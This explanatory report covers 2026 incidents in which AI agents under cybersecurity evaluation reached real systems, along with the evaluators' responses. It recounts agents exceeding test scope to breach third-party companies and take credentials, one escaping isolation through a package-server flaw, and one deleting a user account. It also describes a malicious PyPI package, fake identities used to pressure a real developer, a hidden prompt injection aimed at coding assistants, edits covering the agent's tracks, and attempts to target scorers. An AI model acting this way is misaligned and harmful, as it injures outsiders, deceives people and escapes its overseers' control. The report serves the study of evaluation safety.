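# Real-world harm caused by AI agents during evaluation runs, and how evaluators respond

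## How tests of AI agents work and where they touch real systems

An AI agent is an AI model with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works through many steps on its own. Developers test agents before releasing them, and government institutes and specialist firms test them too. Many of the tests are hacking exercises, because an agent that can break into a computer could also help a criminal do it. The targets are normally machines the tester set up for the purpose. But in 2026, agents in several such tests got into the systems of real companies, published harmful software and tried to deceive people who had no part in any test.

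An evaluation run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from start to score. The runs that caused trouble in 2026 began much like thousands of others, so this section begins with an ordinary one.

### One run, from prompt to score

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides a piece of data, the flag, on another machine, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) presents 898 such tasks, each built around a real flaw from widely used software. The paper describes one run in detail, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 attacked V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

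The run began with a task prompt, a short text describing the environment and the goal. The agent also received a description of the flaw and five lines of code that triggered it. A model only produces text, so other software, called the harness, passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. The harness also sets limits, in this case two hours per task. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.4 averaged about 444 model calls per task, at an estimated cost of $25.

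The commands ran inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions away from other systems. The agent worked in one compartment, and a second held the simulated target, a copy of V8, and the flag, which an ordinary user of that machine had no permission to read. At first the five lines produced only a harmless error on the target. The agent worked out the cause of the flaw, used it to read memory that should have been off limits, and then used that access to get the flag from the target. Wang and colleagues had turned off several protections that a real browser has. When these were turned back on, GPT-5.4 no longer succeeded.

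The scorer is the program that decides whether an agent has solved its task. A correct flag proves that the agent got in, but it doesn't show how. ExploitGym therefore also has another AI agent read the transcript and judge whether the first one used the intended flaw. The transcript is the record of the agent's actions and outputs, including, where the tester can see it, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

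GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 passed the second check. In the other 90 runs it found another way in, usually through a stronger flaw close to the intended one. In a few cases, agents decided that the flaw they had been given was useless and looked for entirely new ones. So agents often stray from the intended path even when everything stays inside the sandbox. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents had also targeted the scorer itself in OpenAI's case.

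Other exercises are much larger. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for hacking tests that the agent has to find its own way through. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, from Irregular, a firm that tests models for several of the big developers, describes a scenario in which the agent helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database. The agent has to survey the company's machines, find private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection, which can take hundreds of turns. In a post on outside testing of its models, OpenAI (2026) describes a range at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, where the agent had to compromise three connected networks to reach a single flag.

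The scope of a test is the set of systems and methods that the evaluator means the agent to use. Anything the agent does outside the scope is an unsanctioned action, whether or not it does damage. Much of the scope is stated only in the prompt, and some of it isn't stated even there. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's prompts told the model that it had no internet access but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Instructions in a prompt also don't block network access. Raftari (2026) notes in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* that being able to reach a machine doesn't establish whether the agent may attack it.

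### Why testers switch off the filters

Released models usually come with cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous hacking activity. Evaluators often switch these off in capability tests because the score would otherwise mostly measure the filters. They want to find the most a model can do, so that the developer can decide which safeguards the finished product needs.

Wang and colleagues measured this effect by turning OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5. In 88.2% of cases the filters stopped the agent before it used any tools. In the rest it got through a handful of requests and did nothing beyond exploring. A developer who saw only those results would learn almost nothing about what the model could do for someone who got past the filters. OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that lift the filters for approved security researchers, and the ExploitGym team worked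 through these programmes.

Switching off the classifiers does not remove a model's safety training. GPT-5.4 still refused 36 times in the ExploitGym runs, and the models in Anthropic's incidents had also been through their normal safety training.

Anthropic says, however, that the safeguards on its public models would also have blocked what its agents did accidentally in the incidents. When a test runs without those safeguards, preventing harm depends almost entirely on isolating the test from real systems. The company describes this kind of testing as "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained."

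One way to get that containment is to use no real network. AISI later studied why a model had attacked strangers. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) again ran the models without classifiers, but a simulator without internet access made up the response to every command, so no action could reach a real system. The simulation made the tests less realistic, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed so much awareness of being in a simulation that the researchers left it out of part of their analysis.

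### Why some tests need a way out

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave its agents internet access to approximate the conditions of a capable human attacker, since real attackers download tools and use online services. Irregular argues that some threat scenarios become so unrealistic offline that the test no longer serves its purpose. Both organizations have an interest in defending the practice, but the argument is sound as far as it goes, because an agent that fails for lack of a common tool may still be able to cause harm.

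Many tests require software packages, ready-made components that agents, like human programmers, install from public registries. OpenAI describes in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident how it tried to allow this without giving agents open internet access. Its sandboxes were supposed to get packages from an internal server, a product called Artifactory, so that they never had to contact a public registry themselves. This is a sensible arrangement, and many companies use something similar. But the server needs its own outside connection to fetch packages, and every agent has to be able to communicate with the server.

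*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) highlights that a capability test can combine an open-ended goal, tools, a way to search and realistic material. The realism also makes mistakes harder for the agent to spot. As Anthropic notes, cyber ranges commonly include lifelike details, so a realistic appearance is not clear evidence that a target is real.

### Three routes to real systems

In the first kind of case, the agent used a connection that nobody knew was open. Irregular's test machines had live internet access, although the prompt described a closed simulation. In one scenario, the fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, so an agent looking for that target could find a real company.

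In AISI's case, by contrast, the institute had opened the connection on purpose, so the agent did not break out of the sandbox. The prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope, but it did not specify what the agent was allowed to do on the open internet.

OpenAI's agents found a previously unknown vulnerability in the package server and used it to escape their isolated environment and reach the public internet. They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

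News coverage has tended to call all of these incidents "rogue AI", a label that Raftari considers of little use to engineers. He separates escapes, in which an agent defeats a working barrier, from misconfigurations, in which the barrier was never there. The difference affects how to judge the agent as well as how to fix the test. An agent that reaches a real system after being told it has no outside access may simply believe it is still inside the test, but that excuse is much weaker if it had to defeat a working barrier to get there.

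How often this happens depends on what one counts. Anthropic found six troublesome runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, counting every cybersecurity run in which the model could have got online. AISI found ten among 122, or about one in twelve, in one exercise on two ranges. METR counted roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents on an improvised message board that was never meant to exist, and 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These figures are hard to compare, but together they suggest that such behaviour is rare across a whole testing programme and can still be common within a single test.

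### Four steps of harm

An agent that tries a password on a stranger's website has touched a real system. So has one that empties the stranger's database. Four steps keep such cases apart, ordered by their effect on people outside the test:

1. An attempt without effect: the agent aims an unsanctioned action at a real system or person, and nothing comes of it.
2. Misuse of a public service: the agent uses a service that is open to anyone in a way that breaks its rules or deceives other users, for example by opening accounts under false names.
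3. Unauthorised access: the agent gets into a system, an account or data that the owner has not opened to it.
4. Loss or damage to a third party: the agent takes private data or credentials away, or it alters, infects or disrupts someone else's system.

In an invented example, an agent has to steal a flag from a fictional bakery chain, but the sandbox is connected to the internet by mistake and a real bakery has the same name. The agent tries twenty passwords on the real bakery's website and all of them fail, so this is an attempt without effect. It then opens an email account as a made-up flour supplier and asks the baker for the password, which is misuse of a public service even if the baker never replies. The twenty-first password works and the agent sees the order page, so it has unauthorised access. If it copies the customer list, the baker has suffered a loss.

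If the agent notices on the order page that the bakery is real and logs out, it has still reached the third step, although stopping there spared the baker something worse. If it never gets in but sends so many guesses that the website goes down, it has caused damage and skipped the two steps in between. If it crashes the tester's own server instead, the event falls outside the scale because no third party suffers. This happened at OpenAI in early July, when agents overloaded the package server. The day the baker spends checking her records is also a real loss, but the scale excludes it because counting it would move almost every attempt that somebody notices to the top step.

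The distinction between reading data and taking it is the hardest to draw, because whatever an agent reads may also end up in its transcript. Data counts as taken when the agent copies it out to keep or use it.

Some reported cases rank low on the scale. *Incident Investigations*, a series by Transluce, a nonprofit that tracks agents on the public internet, includes benchmark runs in which agents tried to get past a website's registration and bot checks. There is no sign that they succeeded. In October, agents in a test by the company Trajectory Labs probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents got no private data, so the case ranks no higher than the second step.

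The steps measure effects, which are a poor guide to how alarming the behaviour was. In AISI's worst run, the agent invented several people to pressure a software developer into accepting malicious code, but the developer refused. The agent got no further than brief access to the sandbox of a suspicious stranger who was testing its code. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces this detail from AISI's technical report. One of Anthropic's models, by contrast, used very basic methods against a poorly protected company and obtained credentials.

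### The main cases of 2026

The table covers the main cases from hacking tests. Most entries rest on the testers' own accounts. Google's case is less well documented because the public record consists of press reports and company statements. *Google Gemini accessed protected systems of 3 real companies* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported that the model guessed passwords in one instance. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) said that it reportedly retrieved no information. For Meta, *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) attributed the internet access to an error by the evaluation partner, and *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reported that the model exploited a third party's security flaw.

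| Tester | Models | Dates | Route | Highest step reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early prototype of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Open by mistake, on Raftari's grouping | Unclear; Anthropic notified affected parties |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, an internal research model | From April 2026 | Open by mistake | Loss or damage: credentials taken |
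| Google, with Irregular | Gemini | May 2026 | Open by mistake | Unauthorised access |
| OpenAI | An internal research model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 8–13 July 2026 | Isolation broken | Loss or damage: private code and data taken |
| AISI | Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–28 July 2026 | Opened on purpose | Unauthorised access, briefly |
| OpenAI, with Irregular | OpenAI models | Reported to OpenAI on 29 July 2026 | Open by mistake | Unauthorised access at least |
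| Meta, with Irregular | A Meta model | Public by 6 August 2026 | Open by mistake | Unauthorised access |

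## Tests that were thought to be offline: the Anthropic and Irregular cases

Anthropic tests the hacking skills of its Claude models before release, and Irregular builds some of the tests. In seven runs of those tests, Claude broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in them. Anthropic reported six of the runs on 30 July 2026 and grouped them into three incidents. In September it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which added a fourth incident, from January, and much more detail about the damage.

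### How the agents got online

All seven agents were working on capture-the-flag exercises with made-up scenarios. In one, Claude played an employee attacking the internal systems of a fictional company. Anthropic had told the agents they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic says neither company knew this until late July.

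The route to the internet differed in each incident. In the first, the agent's compartment had a direct connection. In the second, the agent found login details inside the exercise that gave it access to the real internet. In the third, the machines the agent was supposed to attack were online, and it could reach the internet through them. Some of the agents had to do a little work to get online, but it was the kind a hacking exercise calls for, and none had to defeat a barrier meant to contain them.

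A month after the first disclosure, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The prompt did not add a second layer, because "You do not have internet access" only describes the environment, and an agent that finds this to be false breaks no rule by going online. Anthropic also did not state the scope of the test, although Irregular says that in the scenario behind the first incident the instructions did give the target's name and its addresses on the internal network. Those details identified the target but did not prohibit the agent from attacking other systems.

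Anthropic judged that two ordinary precautions would have exposed the fault sooner: checking every path to the internet before the tests began, and monitoring the logs while they ran. Without live monitoring, an agent that strayed had plenty of time to act, because each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

### The company with a real namesake

In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. Four runs of this test went wrong in similar ways. Anthropic describes the most aggressive run in detail and counts the agent's actions, where an action is one command or other tool use.

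The agent attacked the right target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag. It then looked for anything else that might belong to the fictional company, and found a real company with a nearly identical name and a live web application on the public internet. Within about 50 actions of finding the site, it had downloaded every user's email address, 433 by its own count. After that, it read user data and found secrets in it, deleted a user's account, and copied out chat histories. The attack ended when the company's server stopped responding.

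Across the four runs, the agents took credentials for the company's application and infrastructure. They also got into a database holding several hundred rows of live production data. In every run, the model at some point identified the company as real but carried on.

This is loss or damage to a third party, the highest level on the scale, and it would be even if the account hadn't been deleted. In July, Anthropic called it the most serious impact of the three incidents. The company didn't mention the deletion until September.

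### The package that anyone could install

In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5's task was to break into another fictional company. Among the company's files, it found setup instructions for new developers, which included installing a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. No package of that name existed. The agent worked out that if it published one, the company's systems would install it and run whatever code it contained.

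This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker plants harmful code in software that others will install and trust. Anthropic isn't sure whether the test's designers intended this solution, but considers it plausible. But the agent published its package on the real PyPI.

The agent had settled on the plan by about its seventieth action, but it didn't publish anything until about action 1,400. Most of its effort in between went into getting a PyPI account. It needed an email address to register, but the email providers it tried required a phone number, and it couldn't find a free number. It tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency, but failed at both. It eventually found a free email provider that didn't ask for a phone number, opened the account and published three versions of the malicious package.

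PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. This seemed more serious in July, before Anthropic concluded that all 15 probably belonged to security firms, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for harmful code.

At one of these firms the precaution failed. Its scanner leaked access credentials to the agent, which used them to enter the firm's live database. The agent had never targeted this firm and didn't know it existed when it published the package. It was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

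The run included actions at every level of the scale. The search for money was an attempt without effect, opening an account to spread malware was misuse of a public service, and entering the database was unauthorised access. Taking the firm's credentials was loss or damage, so the run as a whole is rated at that level.

The harm could easily have been wider, since anyone who installed the package during that hour would have run the agent's code. Only scanners seem to have done so, probably partly because PyPI removed it quickly and partly because few people had any reason to look for a package with that name. Anthropic is more worried by the agent's conduct in this run than in any of the others, even though the namesake company seems to have lost more.

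### The targets that disappeared

In the third incident, the agent was a general-purpose research model that Anthropic uses internally. It worked on its task as intended for about 470 actions. Then the test environment automatically shut down the target machine, which had been set to run for only 24 hours. This made the task impossible, and the agent went looking for its target elsewhere.

The agent first tested whether the internet it could see was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a sealed copy. It then scanned the network around its old target. It tried roughly 9,000 targets in all and mistook the live machines it found, which belonged to unrelated third parties, for those of other contestants in the exercise. It tried to get into several and succeeded with one, a company's application that was open to the internet.

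The weaknesses were of well-known types. The company had left credentials on a debug page that was meant for its own programmers but that anyone could read. Its application was also open to SQL injection, in which an attacker hides commands in ordinary input and the database runs them. The agent downloaded files and installed a script for controlling the machine remotely. Several hundred actions after it began attacking neighbouring systems, it found the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

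For nearly all of the 9,000 targets, the scan was at most an attempt that had no effect. The agent took files from one company and altered its system, so that company suffered loss or damage. The agent may have prevented worse harm there by stopping when it did, but it had already been inside the system for a long time.

The January incident, which Anthropic only found in August, began in a similar way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The agent understood that the task had become impossible and tried to end the run with a command, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's harness. It tried to give up seven more times.

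In between, it kept looking for a way to finish the task. It got onto the internet the same way the research model had and reached a machine belonging to a third party. There it found a password in a file and used it to gain administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed the system's settings so that it was easier to get into, and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the agent used up its allowance of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

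This incident also caused loss or damage. Anthropic is less concerned about it than about the other three, largely because the agent tried to quit. That is a reasonable view of the model, but it doesn't reduce the harm to the machine's owner.

In three of the four incidents, the agent turned to real systems only after its own target had disappeared or well over a thousand actions against it had failed. In the second incident, the agent still had a target and found a route to it through the outside world.

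### Simple techniques, weak protection

Anthropic says that in the three incidents it reported, its agents first got in through weaknesses such as weak passwords and unauthenticated endpoints, which are parts of a website that respond without asking for a login. The agents didn't find or use any complex vulnerabilities. Irregular adds that the namesake company's site lacked several common security practices, and that most leading models could easily break into such a site.

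Irregular therefore argues that the namesake incident reveals nothing very notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour. This seems right about capabilities, but it doesn't follow for behaviour, because the difficulty of a break-in has little to do with whether the agent should have attempted it.

A spokesperson for the firm also stressed that the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta hadn't involved "a sophisticated cyber action". Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with the "extensive lengths" to which Mythos 5 went, in Anthropic's words, to get its package published. Both descriptions are fair in a way, because the agent was extremely persistent but each thing it tried was simple.

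When a test is online by mistake, an agent that can do damage with simple techniques puts more outside systems at risk than one that needs a rare flaw, because weak passwords are common.

### OpenAI's model and the same scenario

In one of Irregular's tests, an OpenAI model attacked a real website for the same reason as Opus 4.7. According to OpenAI, the environment was again connected to the internet by accident and the fictional target again shared its name with a real domain, so the model mistook the real site for part of the exercise. It appears to have exploited a basic security flaw, and it found credentials for the site and used them to operate it.

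That is at least unauthorised access. Irregular told OpenAI it had found no impact "beyond the affected site's own data", which suggests some impact on that data. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model copied or changed anything, so a higher grade would be a guess.

Irregular indicated in its August statement that OpenAI's incident involved the same scenario as Anthropic's first. It said that Anthropic's incident involved "a few of our customers" and described different models going after the same real domain. It didn't name OpenAI in this passage, but OpenAI's description matches on the name, the basic flaw and the credentials. Opus 4.7 also noticed accounts on the site with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left. This is limited evidence of a shared scenario, because the accounts could have been left by another of Anthropic's own four runs.

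The two descriptions very likely refer to the same scenario, and probably to the same website, although one detail fits less neatly. Irregular's scenario involves a malicious employee and a production database, whereas Opus 4.7 was looking for the name of a chat user. The descriptions are compatible if that name was in the database. Neither AI company has named the website, so outsiders can't check.

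If so, models from two competing developers got into that company's systems in at least five runs within a few months, and the harm to it is greater than either disclosure alone suggests.

### Irregular's explanation

Irregular says it normally checks the fictional names in its tests against existing companies and websites. In this case it missed a domain that wasn't widely known, which it attributes to human oversight. It also warns that somebody can register a matching domain after a test is built.

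Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that these are three different explanations: a failure of process, an unavoidable limitation and an accident of timing. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes him as saying that only one of them can be the actual cause, and that Irregular doesn't say which. This is a little strict, since the check could have been careless and the domain obscure. But the timing matters for the remedy. Irregular promises to check its names again before each run, which helps most if the domain was new. If the domain was there all along, the firm needs to check more thoroughly as well as more often.

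The name explains only why agents targeted one particular company, and there are two accounts of why they could get online. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, told Bloomberg in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that the firm fixed the problem the same day. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* reports that he also cited time pressure. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release.

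The other version comes from an unnamed person familiar with the matter, cited in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). This person said that the developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left it unclear how each side expected the tests to run. The tests typically had internet access.

In the first version someone made a mistake, while in the second the two sides disagreed without noticing. Anthropic describes both a misunderstanding and a misconfiguration, so its account is consistent with both versions. Perhaps the tests normally ran online, somebody had to switch on the isolation for a customer who wanted them offline, and each side thought the other had done so. This is a guess, but it would fit with Irregular's plan to document the setup of every test with its customers.

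A same-day repair is little evidence of how long the fault had lasted. The early version of Opus 4.6 used a way out in January, and the research model used the same one months later, apparently in June, judging by a date in its reasoning.

Irregular has also argued that the cases should be counted as one incident. In August it wrote that all the public disclosures concerned one underlying issue from a single evaluation scenario, and that the cases were "not materially separate incidents". In September, after Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems, Irregular said that this was the same issue. Constantin (2026) accepted the argument in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. She attributes the cases to one badly configured test environment and so treats them as a matter of managing a supplier. In her view, they would be about what models can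 do if four developers had lost control of four models.

Four developers reported break-ins within two months, but much of this apparent industry-wide pattern came from one supplier's tests. Treating the disclosures as independent evidence about AI models therefore counts one fault several times.

Anthropic's reports contradict the claim that the incidents came from a single scenario. Its first three incidents each took place in a different scenario, and the January incident took place in a fourth. The coincidence of names had nothing to do with the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 targets, and Irregular doesn't examine either in its statement. The incidents do have a cause in common, an internet connection that should have been closed, but as Woodward told The Record, "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident."

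Constantin also thinks a model that behaves aggressively in what it believes is an exercise is doing what it was asked to do. Anthropic took a similar view in July, when it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, but it withdrew that judgement ten days before her article appeared.

Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, but it doesn't say how many simulations it ran, so nobody outside the firm can work out the total number of incidents. Martin reported that Irregular declined to go into details when asked in early August whether other clients had been affected. Google's case became public six weeks later.

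Irregular says it has no evidence that any customer's systems were breached, but this is easy to misread for a similar reason. Its customers are the AI developers, not the companies the agents broke into.

Irregular says it will publish a white paper on best practices for running such tests safely, including standards for internet access. In early November, about three months after announcing the paper, Irregular was still working on it and had not given a publication date.

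## Tests with internet access on purpose: the UK AI Security Institute case

In late July 2026, some of the agents that AISI had deliberately given internet access acted against people who had no part in the test. One agent spent more than a day trying to get malware into a free program and invented people to argue for it.

### Two ranges and an open connection

AISI was comparing two versions of a cyber range called Doing Life, an existing one and a harder new one. It tested seven models on them in 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. Each agent worked in its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, with a standard set of hacking tools.

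The agents had open internet access and ran without cyber classifiers. AISI meant them to attack only the simulated networks, but the prompt set no rules for using the internet and didn't rule out deceiving people. AISI says it hadn't previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. It also admits it had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open access was standard in AISI's cyber testing at the time but no longer is.

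Willison was surprised that AISI had put no network restrictions on the agents. Given that and the missing classifiers, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets. This is fair criticism of the set-up, but the attacks were not inevitable, since AISI found no unsanctioned actions in the other 112 runs, most of which had the same unrestricted access.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

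AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, spread over 10 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

Mythos 5 strayed in about one run in five and GPT-5.6 Sol in one run in 35. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. That estimate is unreliable because agents in separate runs found and used each other's accounts, and GPT-5.6 Sol's one bad run used something that a Mythos 5 agent had left behind. The count of actions is even less reliable than the count of runs, because most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort in a single run.

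Conditions also varied between runs, because one range was harder than the other and some runs had a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible by legitimate means. If Mythos 5 got more of the hard or faulty runs, that alone would raise its rate.

The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence of how they behave, because they averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model that strays in one run out of ten would have an almost 40% chance of completing nine runs without straying.

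Järviniemi and colleagues later compared eight models more fairly by running them through the same 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, the same order as in July. But the rates for OpenAI's models ranged from zero for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra, and two of Anthropic's newer models were at or close to zero. So the July figures are a poor guide even to which developer's models behave better.

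### The attack on an open-source project

The most serious run, by a Mythos 5 agent, lasted 34.5 hours. *UK Cyber Test*, Gooding's post for the security company Socket, describes how it began. The agent hadn't found a way into the simulated network, and because of the faulty prompt it treated the intended entry point as off limits. It searched the public internet for words connected with the fictional setting. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code and comment on each other's work, it found a project whose name happened to contain one of those words.

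The agent then came across a developer whose email address matched something it had already seen in the range's network records. This second coincidence seemed to confirm the first, and the agent concluded that two developers and their projects belonged to the exercise. Neither developer had any connection with AISI.

The agent's main target was myNetwork, a program that scans computer networks. The agent expected a machine inside the range to install the program's next update automatically, so getting its own code into that update would give it a way into the machine. A Mythos 5 agent in Anthropic's tests had used similar reasoning when it published a malicious package on PyPI, but there it could publish the package itself. On GitHub, an outsider can normally only propose a change (a pull request), which the project's maintainer decides whether to accept, so this agent had to persuade the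 maintainer to accept its code.

The agent researched the maintainers, collected their email addresses and opened GitHub accounts under false names. It used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. The Tor traffic later set off AISI's alarm. The agent then submitted a plausible bug fix containing hidden malware as "miraholt31". AISI found three successive versions of the malware.

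According to a Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026), Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the malware and exposed it by posting a warning on the project's page. He had been turned down for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects to work on that he could show employers.

The agent replied that its code was harmless. It then used a second account to join the discussion as "Lena Brandt", supposedly an engineer in Germany, who claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong with it. Using the first account, the agent thanked the second for its "independent verification". Willison reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned the timing of the second comment so that it would read as "independent feedback rather than coordinated".

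Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, for a second opinion. Both confirmed his suspicion, and he stood by his warning. He thought he was arguing with a human hacker until AISI contacted him.

After Demir challenged it, the agent tried to make its earlier activity look harmless. It edited its posts, altered the history of its proposed change, and claimed the malicious code had been left in by accident after private testing. It kept urging the maintainer to accept the change and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer sided with Demir and closed the pull request "for security reasons".

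AISI wrote in its technical report that it had never seen "deception of this severity that was targeted at a real person, unprompted". Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that AISI saw the unprompted deception as the main difference from the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In the earlier cases of deception METR documented, the agents had deceived automated graders.

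Järviniemi and colleagues found that the agent called the targets of its deception "personas" and wrongly described real people as simulated. AISI could not establish when, or to what extent, the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

Evaluators normally see only a summary of Mythos 5's chain of thought, written by a smaller Anthropic model. At one point, the smaller model refused to continue summarising because it would not assist with plans involving social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). AISI took this as support for the view that the main model's reasoning was deceptive. The refusal shows that the agent was planning a deception, but not that it had bad intent, because a plan to fool a fictional character could look much the same in a summary as a plan to fool a real person.

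AISI's technical report also records Mythos 5 pulling back from more extensive hacking, according to Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*.

### Messages to developers and instructions for their tools

Besides arguing publicly, the agent contacted the two developers directly through an online file-transfer service, using invented sender names. Two of its five transfers contained malicious files. In the other three, it urged the maintainer to accept the pull request and release a new version of the program.

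The malicious files could have done more harm than the pull request. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that they were meant to infect the developers' computers and steal their GitHub credentials. With those credentials, the agent could have approved its own code without the maintainer's agreement. AISI couldn't establish whether anyone opened the files.

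The agent also tried to recruit other AI systems. Many programmers now use coding assistants, AI agents that read a project's files and discussions and can run commands on the programmer's computer. A prompt injection is text that such a system reads as part of its work and mistakes for an instruction. The agent put one in a bug report on myPhotos, another project by the maintainer of myNetwork, and hid it from people reading the page. In it, the agent addressed three popular coding assistants by name (Claude Code, Codex and Cursor) and told them to download and run a script.

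Elsewhere the agent left a fake automated message claiming that somebody had already approved its pull request, so that the next AI agent to read it might complete the merge. It had some reason to expect such a reader, because the repository contained the kind of file that programmers write for Claude Code, which suggested that the maintainer worked with an AI assistant. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often went further and concluded from the same file that the maintainer was an AI agent.

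No source reports that a coding assistant obeyed the hidden instruction. But the maintainer would have needed to do much less for this attack to work than for the pull request, only letting an assistant read the project's bug reports without agreeing to anything.

### Accounts that later agents took over

A different Mythos 5 run produced far more material on GitHub but involved less direct contact with people. *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a review of the incident by the company Chaos Labs, reports 145 repositories (folders for code), 33 software releases and four GitHub organisations.

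Some of the repositories contained malicious package files. GitHub's Dependabot service checks which packages a project uses and proposes updates. When it processed the agent's files, the agent's code ran in at least 53 of the service's isolated containers. AISI found no sign that the code escaped the containers or compromised GitHub's own systems.

The agent in the same run also left an access token, which works much like a password, in a public post on GitHub. AISI had set up its runs so that agents could not communicate with each other, but they could all reach GitHub. Agents in other runs found the token and took control of the account. They used one of its repositories to leave each other instructions on how to reuse what was there.

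One agent wrote rules of engagement for the others. It advised them not to use up the account's shared allowance of requests and asked them to post any solutions they found. The Record describes this cooperation as spontaneous. AISI had assigned the agents the same challenge but hadn't asked them to work together.

When GitHub suspended the account, Mythos 5 appealed against the suspension while posing as a human.

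The shared account also made the test less valid, because a run in which an agent gets accounts and advice from another agent no longer measures what it can do on its own. If one of the agents had posted a full solution to the range, agents in later runs could have copied it, and their scores would have overstated the model's skill.

### What GPT-5.6 Sol did

Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's unsanctioned actions happened in one run. In the first, it found the token that the Mythos 5 agent had exposed. OpenAI says the model used the token to check whether a machine inside the range was regularly contacting GitHub or another update service. It was looking for a way in through software updates, as Mythos 5 had done. It also tried to recover the account and get around request limits, and it registered accounts with outside companies that provide network services.

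In the second, it ran a DNS server on its own test machine and made the server reachable from the public internet. DNS servers translate website names into network addresses. The server held attack code for a known flaw in a program on the range, so the intended target was part of the exercise. The set-up didn't work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

AISI classed these actions as unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the range, and because the agent could have completed the task without them. GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were much less serious than those of Mythos 5, because it used outside services to reach the right target, while the Mythos 5 agent in the longest run had chosen the wrong one. The account that GPT-5.6 Sol took over belonged to another test agent, so its actions amount to misuse of a public service at most.

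This run would probably have gone differently without Mythos 5. GPT-5.6 Sol might still have set up its server, but it would have had no token from another agent to reuse.

### No harm found, by a narrow margin

AISI reported in August that its investigation had found no resulting real-world harm. It had reviewed all 122 runs, which contained 212,840 messages. In October, AISI (2026) made the stronger claim that "no real-world harm was caused". The August wording is easier to defend because transcripts record what the agents did but are a poor record of what happened on other people's computers. AISI also didn't know whether the developers had opened the malicious files.

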